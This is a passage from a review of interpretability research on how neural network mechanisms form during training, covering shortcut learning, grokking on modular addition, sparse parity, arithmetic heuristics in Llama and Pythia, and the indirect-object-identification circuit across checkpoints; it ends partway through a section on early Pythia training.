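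Hermann and colleagues analyze networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They derive that such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. $\mu$ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature is more than about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so it could be very small.

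The same trade-off appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network to classify birds, and varied how well the background predicted the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type fell much more than an ideal classifier's would. Removing parts of the background or its colour raised accuracy on those birds. A rule found in a weak model is thus more likely to persist if the capable model's training data make it as easy to learn.

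### Competition between two rules during training

These results mostly describe the end of training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models how the shortcut and the core feature compete during training. It assumes that a network contains one subnetwork for each, and that the core feature always gives the right answer. Each training example pushes the network to improve mainly one of the two subnetworks, and the example's payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. The push with the higher payoff becomes more common, apart from occasional random switches.

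Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the amounts of training that the core and shortcut subnetworks have received, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure the interference between them. The payoffs are then:

| | Update improves the core subnetwork | Update improves the shortcut subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Example pushes for the core feature | $1+\gamma w_2-w_1$ | $-\gamma(1+\gamma w_2-w_1)$ |
| Example pushes for the shortcut | $\gamma(1-w_2-\gamma w_1)$ | $1-w_2-\gamma w_1$ |

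Suppose the shortcut starts out ahead, with $w_1 = 0.02$, $w_2 = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If all the examples push the network toward the core feature, the value for each is 1.18, compared with 0.59 if they all push it toward the shortcut. But pushing toward the core feature gives an example a higher value only when more than about 57% of the examples already do so. The network can therefore get stuck on the shortcut even though the core feature would reduce the loss more.

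Li, Gai and Zhang prove that, in this model, the shortcut dominates in the long run if every update averages over the whole dataset, but the core feature dominates if each update uses a small random batch. Roughly, this is because some small batches happen to contain mostly examples that push the network toward the core feature, and the push succeeds in those batches. They add that if a network learns too much of the shortcut early on, this may be very hard to reverse in practice.

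One experiment compared training on the whole dataset in each update with training on batches of 128, using coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and colour gave the right answer 90% of the time. The networks learned to use colour quickly and relied more on the digit's shape later. Accuracy on new images was 97.10% with whole-dataset updates and 98.06% with batches.

### What accuracy alone can rule out

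Those two scores are enough to show that neither network relied on colour alone. Let $q$ be the share of test examples on which a shortcut gives the right answer, and let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the same test. Even if the model gets all of those examples right, they add at most $q$ to its accuracy. The rest, $a-q$, has to come from the examples that break the shortcut, which make up $1-q$ of the test. The model's accuracy on them is therefore

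$$a_{\text{break}} \geq \frac{a-q}{1-q}$$

Suppose colour gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 images and a model gets 980 right. At most 900 of its right answers can come from images where colour works, so it must be right on at least 80 of the other 100. The bound for $q = 0.9$ and $a = 0.98$ is therefore 80% of the images where colour fails.

For the networks that Li, Gai and Zhang trained, the bound is 71% with whole-dataset updates and 81% with small batches. So even the network that should end up using the shortcut, according to the theory, classified most of the colour-breaking digits correctly. The theorem describes the long-run state of an idealised game, which actual training evidently didn't reach.

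The addition networks from the first section give a tighter result. The simple carry rule is right on about 83% of random problems, and the best networks make fewer than ten mistakes in a million. They must therefore be right on more than 99.99% of the problems the rule gets wrong, so they can't be using only that rule.

The bound weakens as the shortcut becomes more accurate. For a model with 98% accuracy, it falls from 80% to 33% if the shortcut is right 97% of the time, and to zero if the shortcut is right 98% of the time. If the shortcut is perfect on the available data, no examples break it and the bound is undefined. This was the case for the networks that classified digits stacked on vehicles. They could have reached their 100% accuracy using only the digit, only the vehicle or both, and Shah and colleagues had to break the link between digit and vehicle to find out which.

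The bound also has to be computed on examples that the model did not train on. One of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained with the 95% feature scored 99.8% on its training data, which implies at least 96% accuracy on the exceptions, but it had memorised them. On new examples it scored 94.9%, slightly below the 95% that the shortcut alone would get, so the bound gives no minimum above zero for its accuracy on new exceptions.

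Even with a high bound, the model could still use the colour shortcut by default and override it when the digit's shape is clear. Li, Gai and Zhang retrained only the final layer of a network on coloured digits, once to predict the digit group and once to predict the colour. Three of the 32 neurons feeding that layer were enough to predict the digit group, and one was enough to predict the colour. The network therefore still contained colour information, though this doesn't show whether its original answers depended on it.

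### The order in which language models acquire skills

Nobody has a comparable theory for large language models, but the order in which they learn is partly predictable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters to find when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each of 53 simple tasks and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and the chained version also puts the answer in capitals.

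Tasks emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models (range 0.64 to 0.93). Copying came early, then simple changes such as capitalisation, then grammatical changes, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, a chained task emerged no earlier than its parts, though some of these may be ties because the researchers used only about 20 checkpoints per model. In the other 22 cases, it emerged before at least one of its parts, and in three of those before both.

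The agreement depends on how one defines learning. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. This matters when comparing weak and capable models, because two models that are both halfway to their best scores may differ considerably in what they can do.

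Liu and colleagues suggest that passing a fixed threshold plausibly marks the formation of a circuit, but the order in which models learn skills is evidence about behaviour. Two models could both learn to capitalise before they learn to translate, yet do each task differently from one another. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a chained task would develop from other tasks with similar internal activity. The predictions were fairly good, explaining between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model's simple skills evidently don't fully show how it combines them.

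### Predictions for experiments

The theory predicts that what happens to an early rule depends on what the rule does. A rule that handles its own part of a task should survive as a component, and ablating it in the capable model should hurt performance on that part. The column sum in the addition networks looks like such a rule. A shortcut that fits all the training data should also survive, possibly as the whole mechanism, until someone changes the data or the training method. In that case, a weak model could be an excellent guide to a stronger one trained on the same data.

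The prediction is much less definite for a shortcut with exceptions. A better rule should be more likely to develop if the exceptions are common, hard to memorise and easy to explain with another available feature. Small batches may also help it develop, while greater depth may make it less likely. But no theorem here gives the share of exceptions at which a language model would switch rules. The proofs also mostly treat the competing features as given, but a researcher with only a weak model usually doesn't know what the better rule will be.

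The theory also explains little about what happens to the old rule once a network learns to use a better one. Some of the parentheses networks seem to have kept the old rule despite near-perfect accuracy on strings like those in their training data, so finding out requires tracking the mechanism itself through training, not just accuracy.

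## Small networks whose final mechanism forms before their accuracy rises

The most complete studies of how a mechanism forms during training use small networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. For much of training, these networks fail on new problems even though the mechanism that will later solve them is already developing.

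### Grokking on modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

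Grokking depends on limited data and on regularisation, which favours simpler solutions. The networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, and with enough training pairs they learned seen and unseen pairs at the same time. Nanda and colleagues also trained a network on five-digit addition. It grokked when trained on only 700 problems, but training and test loss fell together when every step used new random problems.

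They suggest that memorising takes more weight for every extra example, while a general method takes the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, weight decay favours the general method, although the network takes longer to find it. According to Barez and colleagues, a later version of this explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked returns to memorising after further training on a much smaller dataset.

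### How the finished network adds

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, it represents $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using the angle-addition identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

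The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, because $a+b-c$ is then 0 or 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns.

For example, suppose numbers wrap around at 5 and the problem is 3 + 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 72°, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, the position of 2. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the highest score is for 2.

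With 113 numbers, a single circle separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five circles count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

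Ablations support this description. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions through which the neurons pass on these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

### The mechanism during training

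Knowing the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and split the network's outputs into two parts. One part consists of the waves in $a+b$ at those frequencies, which the general method produces. The other part contains everything else, including most of what the network has memorised. They used this split to define two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the waves at the five frequencies and a constant. It falls when the general method starts to give good answers by itself.
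- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. It rises when the network's answers to those pairs start to depend on the general method.

These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
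| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

At epoch 9,000, a network contains both a memorising mechanism and a general one, though its accuracy alone would suggest that it has only memorised. The general mechanism already contributes to its answers on the training pairs, and by itself would do better on unseen pairs than the whole network does. The whole network does worse because the memorising mechanism, which is of little use on unseen pairs, still dominates its answers to them. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorising mechanism, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

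An accurate account of why this weak network fails would describe a mechanism that the network soon loses as it becomes capable. The mechanism that lasts has little visible effect on the weak network's accuracy, so ablating parts of the network and checking only whether accuracy on unseen pairs falls would miss it.

### What the measures owe to hindsight

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for because they had already analyzed the finished network. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of the 56 distinct frequencies, and different networks use different ones. One network they trained to add modulo 109 used 29, 37, 38 and 49. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures usually come from the completed mechanism. These measures show that the general mechanism was present early, but not that someone with only the early network would have found it.

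One measurement in the study requires less hindsight because it tracks how far the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones. A researcher would only have to suspect that waves matter. But this concentration increased sharply only during cleanup, when accuracy was rising too. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

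There is some evidence from modular addition that a mechanism found in one network can help decide what to measure in another. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) cites a study in which Sivasankar measured how well the parts of the circular mechanism had synchronised. The measure reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, and about 1,700 steps before on average. Someone who knew the algorithm from elsewhere could therefore have predicted grokking, though only fairly late in training.

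### Hidden progress on parity

A progress measure can also come from theory. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the numbers at $k$ fixed positions, which the network has to discover. This is hard because a guess with even one wrong position does no better than chance. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions.

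Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. They probably weren't searching at random until they got lucky, because a random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. How long a run took also depended mostly on its starting parameters, and much less on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues trace the hidden progress to the gradient. For a single neuron with equal starting weights, five inputs and an answer that depends on two of them, their formula gives an average gradient of size 3/16 for each relevant input and 1/16 for each irrelevant one. Training can therefore favour the relevant inputs from the first step, long before the network's accuracy rises. The difference shrinks as the number of inputs grows, so its effect takes many steps to build up on larger problems.

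This suggests tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

In the experiments, this quantity changed gradually while accuracy stayed flat, and it distinguished networks that were learning parity from networks trained on noise. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the finished network. In theory, the first gradient alone is enough to identify which inputs matter if the batch of examples is large enough. A researcher who already knows that the task is parity could then use an untrained network to predict which inputs the capable one will use.

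In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) examined which neurons determine a network's answers. They trained networks with 1,000 neurons on a parity task with 40 inputs, three of them relevant, using only 1,000 examples so that the networks would grok. Before test accuracy jumped, a large share of the neurons affected the answers. Afterwards, six neurons were enough to reproduce all of the network's answers in three of the runs, and eight in the other two.

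The neurons in the final group were hard to identify in advance because, until shortly before grokking, their weights were on average about as large as those of a randomly chosen group. Their weights then grew quickly while those of most other neurons shrank. Merrill and colleagues describe the final group as largely inactive during memorisation, so this network may contain less of its final mechanism early on than the modular addition network does. However, weight size is a crude measure, because the weights could have been aligning with the relevant inputs without getting larger.

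They also found that a transformer trained on modular addition was already right on some unseen pairs while it was still memorising, before it grokked the task. The share it got right matched what it would get by swapping the two numbers and using the memorised answer, such as answering 8 + 3 with the answer to 3 + 8. On modular division, where the order matters, accuracy on unseen pairs was close to zero before grokking. Swapping is a sound heuristic for addition, and the final circular method also treats the two numbers alike, but finding the heuristic would not have revealed that the final method uses circles.

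### Attempts to predict the jump

Other researchers have looked for warning signs that do not depend on knowing the algorithm. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, reports that on modular arithmetic the loss starts to curve much more steeply in certain directions 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy rises. Blocking gradient movement in those directions prevented grokking, but increasing the curvature did not speed it up. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) uses dropout, which switches off random neurons, and finds that before grokking, test accuracy varies more from one random selection to the next. *ILDR* (2026) uses the network's internal activity on held-out examples, comparing the distances between classes with the distances within them.

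A researcher who saw one of these signals could reasonably expect a weak network's accuracy to jump soon but would not know which rule the network was about to use.

Even the timing can be hard to detect. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained 1,000 networks to decide whether two numbers are both odd or both even, rather than one of each. Only 177 finished with at least 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. In four networks that clearly grokked, a version of restricted loss began falling only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The measures from the parity study gave no useful warning either, because the weights stopped moving away from their starting values early on and the relevant feature grew only around the time of the jump in accuracy.

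Lin and Wang did find an earlier change by altering weight decay for 500 epochs and then returning it to normal for the rest of training. Early in training, these alterations had erratic effects on when the network generalised. Starting roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy, stronger increases in weight decay consistently made it generalise sooner, and stronger reductions made it generalise later. Something in the network had therefore changed without affecting the other measures. This can't serve as an advance warning, though, because the pattern is visible only after every altered copy has been trained until it generalises.

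### Different algorithms for the same sums

In the examples so far, the capable network has been a later version of the weak one. A separately trained network with a slightly different design may not add in the same way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention used the method described above, which the paper calls the clock. Those with attention fixed to be uniform mostly used another method, called the pizza.

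The clock needs to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of their midpoint, which requires only absolute values. It gives candidate $c$ the score

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a network can't tell from the midpoint whether the sum is 8 or 10. Networks that use the pizza algorithm partly avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, such a network was 32.8% accurate.

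Stronger attention made networks more likely to use the clock, though wider networks needed more attention before they switched to it. All the networks in this comparison had perfect validation accuracy, so neither method is a sign of a weak network. But with the same attention setting, a narrow network could use the clock while a wider one used the pizza. Many networks used neither in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

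Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed whole groups of neurons in hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes both as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Roughly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of regularly spaced numbers, and together these sets single out the right one.

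This shared description is useful for predicting what is inside another network, because someone who had studied a clock network would know to look for groups of neurons with a common frequency. It is less useful for predicting errors, because pizza networks, unlike clock networks, do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

Pizza networks may also contain leftovers from early training. In the one that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, the three main circles were 99.7% accurate by themselves and the three secondary circles were 16.7% accurate. The secondary circles separate exactly the pairs that the main ones confuse. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the secondary circles form early to compensate for this weakness and that weight decay later makes them unimportant, though they remain visible in how the network represents numbers. If so, a circle that matters in a weak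 checkpoint could still be easy to find in the capable network while contributing almost nothing to its answers.

### Changes after accuracy is perfect

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for the mechanism without assuming what it would be. The method finds directions along which a network's internal activity varies a lot and strongly affects the output. A set of these directions counts as an algorithmic core if the network still does the task with only those directions and performs at about chance without them.

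Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. All of them grokked at around epoch 800, and their cores formed at the same time. Schiffman also fitted a simple model of how each core changes when an input goes up by one. Before grokking, the fitted model showed no clean rotation, but at grokking it became a set of rotations, as the circular method predicts. An automated method therefore rediscovered the general mechanism, but only once the networks had become capable. This is consistent with the earlier growth that Nanda and colleagues found, because a partly formed mechanism would fail Schiffman's test while memorised answers still outweighed it.

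After the networks grokked, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 as training continued to epoch 20,000 with weight decay. The number of rotations approached 26, the maximum for 53 numbers, though one would be enough in principle. Without weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed compact.

Weight decay makes a mechanism bigger because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a single rotation has to produce a margin of 1 between right and wrong answers, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$. Ten equally useful rotations can produce 0.1 each, for a total penalty of $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$.

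The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but reducing accuracy to chance required removing many more. This redundancy makes ablation results harder to compare, as it does in the accurate networks that Quirke and colleagues trained.

Truong found a change in the opposite direction in the effective rank of the network's representation of numbers, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In one network without attention, the rank was about 48 at grokking and about 12 after much longer training. In another network, which never fully generalised, it was 46 at the same stage and stayed at around 42. Measuring the rank only at the transition would hardly have distinguished the two networks. In transformers the rank fell less, and at grokking it was 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. Truong and Schiffman measured different things in different networks,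 so a representation might become more compact while the later computation becomes more redundant.

Generalisation can also be temporary. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes training without weight decay for ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then collapsed, while training accuracy stayed perfect.

Schiffman also extracted cores from six language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each model, a single direction largely controlled whether the verb agreed with a singular or plural subject. Removing it destroyed the agreement, and reversing it made the wrong verb more likely than the right one. On a task that requires working out which of two named people received something, the models passed information between cores at two positions in the sentence. A map between these positions,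 fitted to one model, predicted on average 60% of another model's response to a change in the first core, compared with 77% for a map fitted to that other model. These results suggest that mechanisms can be similar across large differences in size, but all six models could do both tasks, so the results don't show what a failing model would have contained.

### An early mechanism that a later one reuses

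In grokking, the general mechanism replaces memorisation, but a network can also keep what it learned first and build on it. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition in which either number could be a variable. In a typical problem, $b$ is set to 17 and the network must compute $b + 19$. The network first learned to add plain numbers, and could do this almost perfectly while still learning to look up variables.

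In the finished network, the first attention layer links each value to its variable, and the second moves the right values to the position where the network outputs its answer. A block of neurons then adds them, using the same method whether they came from variables or directly from the problem. When Exoo and colleagues ran this block alone on every pair of numbers, it was 99.94% accurate.

A checkpoint from the middle of this training can add plain numbers but does poorly on problems with variables. Interpreting it would reveal one component of the later mechanism, but not the lookup that the network still lacks. The detailed analysis covers a single training run, and the researchers expect other runs to give the same result but have not established this. The task also favours reuse, because adding plain numbers is one of the steps in adding variables.

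## Language models examined at successive points in training

The networks in the previous section each learned a single task. A language model learns thousands of tasks at once from ordinary text, so researchers studying how it learned one of them have to follow that task through a series of checkpoints. Many researchers use Pythia because its developers released 154 checkpoints of each model. Training lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or 300 billion in total.

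Research on arithmetic and on a puzzle about names suggests that models keep using much the same kind of mechanism once they can do the task. But researchers who studied the names puzzle earlier in training, when models do worse than chance, found something quite different.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". None had extra training in arithmetic. Each number was given to the models as a single token, whereas the small addition networks that Quirke and colleagues trained received separate digits.

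Their main example is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. They ran it on "226 − 68 =" while patching in values from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", one component at a time. They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where blocks of neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, could recover the answer only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only 200 neurons, about 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

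Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. It raises the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, for numbers in that range. The neuron is active for 226 − 68, which equals 158, but it can't distinguish 158 from 159.

Other neurons have to narrow the answer down. Suppose one favours results that end in 8 and another favours results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. These two neurons are made up, but Nikankin and colleagues found both kinds of rule. If each of the three neurons adds one point to the answers it favours, 158 gets three points. The numbers 168 and 178 get only two, because they leave remainders of 0 and 3. No other number gets more than two, so the model answers 158.

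Some neurons respond to a property of only one of the two numbers, such as the first being even. These often pass information to later neurons instead of favouring particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". It differs both from a general method, such as subtracting column by column, and from a memorised table of answers.

### Testing the heuristics

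The researchers defined several types of heuristic based on the activity of many neurons. A neuron might respond to numbers in a certain range, to numbers with a certain remainder, to a pattern of digits such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. In division, some neurons favour a small set of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7.

They then classified the neurons automatically. If 1,000 pairs of numbers fit a rule, for example, they took the 1,000 pairs for which the neuron was most active and counted how many fit the rule. For rules about the result, they also took into account how much the neuron raised the score of the right answer. They assigned the neuron to the rule if the overlap was at least 60%. This procedure labeled 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each type of arithmetic.

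The 60% threshold is strict for a narrow rule but much less so for a broad one. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%. The labels alone are therefore weak evidence that the model calculates in this way.

Ablation provides better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons labelled with a particular heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on prompts that fitted the heuristic, and by less on prompts that didn't. A partial drop makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. To test this, they ablated neurons from all the heuristics that should apply to each prompt at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

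They also compared 50 prompts the model got right with 50 it got wrong to see why it makes mistakes. The failed prompts had more applicable neurons on average, so the errors weren't due to a shortage of heuristics, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model therefore seems to use the same kinds of heuristics when it succeeds and when it fails. This explanation of the errors is incomplete, because the comparison didn't measure how much the neurons supported the wrong answers.

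### The arithmetic heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues then analysed Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic.

The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well the circuit performed with all the heuristic neurons it had then, and with only those that the final model also has. The shared neurons supplied 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. The other neurons contributed less, and the model gradually stopped using them.

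The researchers also checked whether a different mechanism did the arithmetic earlier in training. At every checkpoint, ablating 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A separate mechanism is therefore unlikely to have been able to answer those prompts without the heuristics.

Interpreting the model at step 23,000 would therefore have revealed a lot about how the final model does arithmetic. In the modular addition networks, weight decay removed the memorising mechanism after a general one had formed. In Pythia-6.9B, the crude rules of the earlier checkpoint mostly remained, and further training added more.

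The 79% figure is an average across checkpoints, though, and later checkpoints have more in common with the final model, so the share at step 23,000 could be lower. The ablations used only prompts that each checkpoint answered correctly. By step 23,000 the model had trained on about 48 billion tokens, or 16% of its training data, and these results don't show what produced its wrong answers before then. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

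Heuristics can also last through training even if the model barely improves at the task. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, 2022) trained RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, and saved it after each of 83 passes through its data. They tested it on prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in", followed by a blank. The heuristics included choosing the place that most often appears in the same sentences as Obama, whatever the question, and choosing the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the person is. The estimated influence of both levelled off after about 20 passes. Accuracy stayed around 22%, however, so this is evidence about a model that remained weak. They estimated the influence from the model's answers and an assumed causal diagram, and did not examine its internal mechanism.

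### The same neurons in code and word problems

A model can do arithmetic well in one format and poorly in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, got 21% of multiplications right in symbols and 73% in code. The eight-billion-parameter model got 75% and 97%.

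They identified the most important neurons for each format separately and found a small set that all three formats share. In the eight-billion-parameter model, they then took problems that it got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, using about 50 neurons per layer, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

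Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats mostly use the same circuit and that the failures come from differences in its activity. This would be encouraging for anyone who studies failures, because a failed answer wouldn't necessarily come from a different mechanism. But the repair copied neuron activity from a successful run that had already worked out the answer, and many of those neurons directly favour particular answers. The repair therefore shows that the failing run can still produce an answer through these neurons, but not why their activity was wrong in the first place.

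The shared neurons had similar roles across formats, but often not identical ones. On average, only 31% fell into exactly the same families of heuristic in all three formats. The researchers identified the neurons using only correct answers and studied finished models, so their results don't extend the training record to steps before 23,000.

### The names puzzle and its circuit

The best-studied task in this area is indirect object identification. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", because her name has appeared only once. Researchers usually score the task by the difference between the logits of the two names:

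$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John})$$

A positive difference means that the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. The difference in logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 1 means that Mary is about 2.7 times as likely as John.

Tigges and colleagues followed this task and three others through the training of Pythia models. In the greater-than task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two tasks are choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing a pronoun that fits a person's name. Most of the models learned each task after a similar number of training tokens, and all but the smallest, which has 70 million parameters, ended up about equally good at it.

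Starting from an earlier analysis of GPT-2 Small, the researchers worked out how Pythia-160M solves the names puzzle at the end of training. Its circuit has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that John has already appeared. These include induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and what followed it.
2. Other heads, called S-inhibition heads because they work against the repeated subject, pass this information to the end of the prompt.
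3. Name-mover heads use it to attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of John directly, without relying on the S-inhibition heads.

The larger models use the same main steps with small differences. For example, their circuits include heads that specialise in detecting repeated tokens, which the circuit in Pythia-160M lacks.

### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

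The heads that carry out these steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 started to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Performance didn't drop, because other heads took over. Similarly, in the greater-than task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11, lost this role late in training while another head became better at it.

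To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered at different checkpoints. For example, they divided the effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the name movers. A ratio of 100% would mean the S-inhibition heads accounted for all of that influence.

These measurements cover models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads together. They stayed fairly stable even as individual heads changed roles. A researcher who analysed an earlier competent checkpoint would therefore have described the final algorithm fairly well but misidentified some of the heads.

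This evidence for a stable algorithm comes from only one of the four tasks. For the other three, the researchers tracked performance and the circuits' sizes and components. They designed the ratios after working out the final circuit, so the ratios measure how much of the final algorithm is present at each checkpoint. If an earlier checkpoint also used a different method, that method would show up only indirectly, as a lower ratio.

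Tigges and colleagues calculated the ratios only once the circuit contained every type of head. They warn that circuits from checkpoints that do a task badly are mostly not meaningful. Their finding of stability therefore applies only after the model has become capable, and does not cover the earlier period when it was weak.

### Models that prefer the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at the period before that and found that Pythia models go through an early stage of training in which they systematically prefer the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose correctly between Mary and John on only 31.7% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

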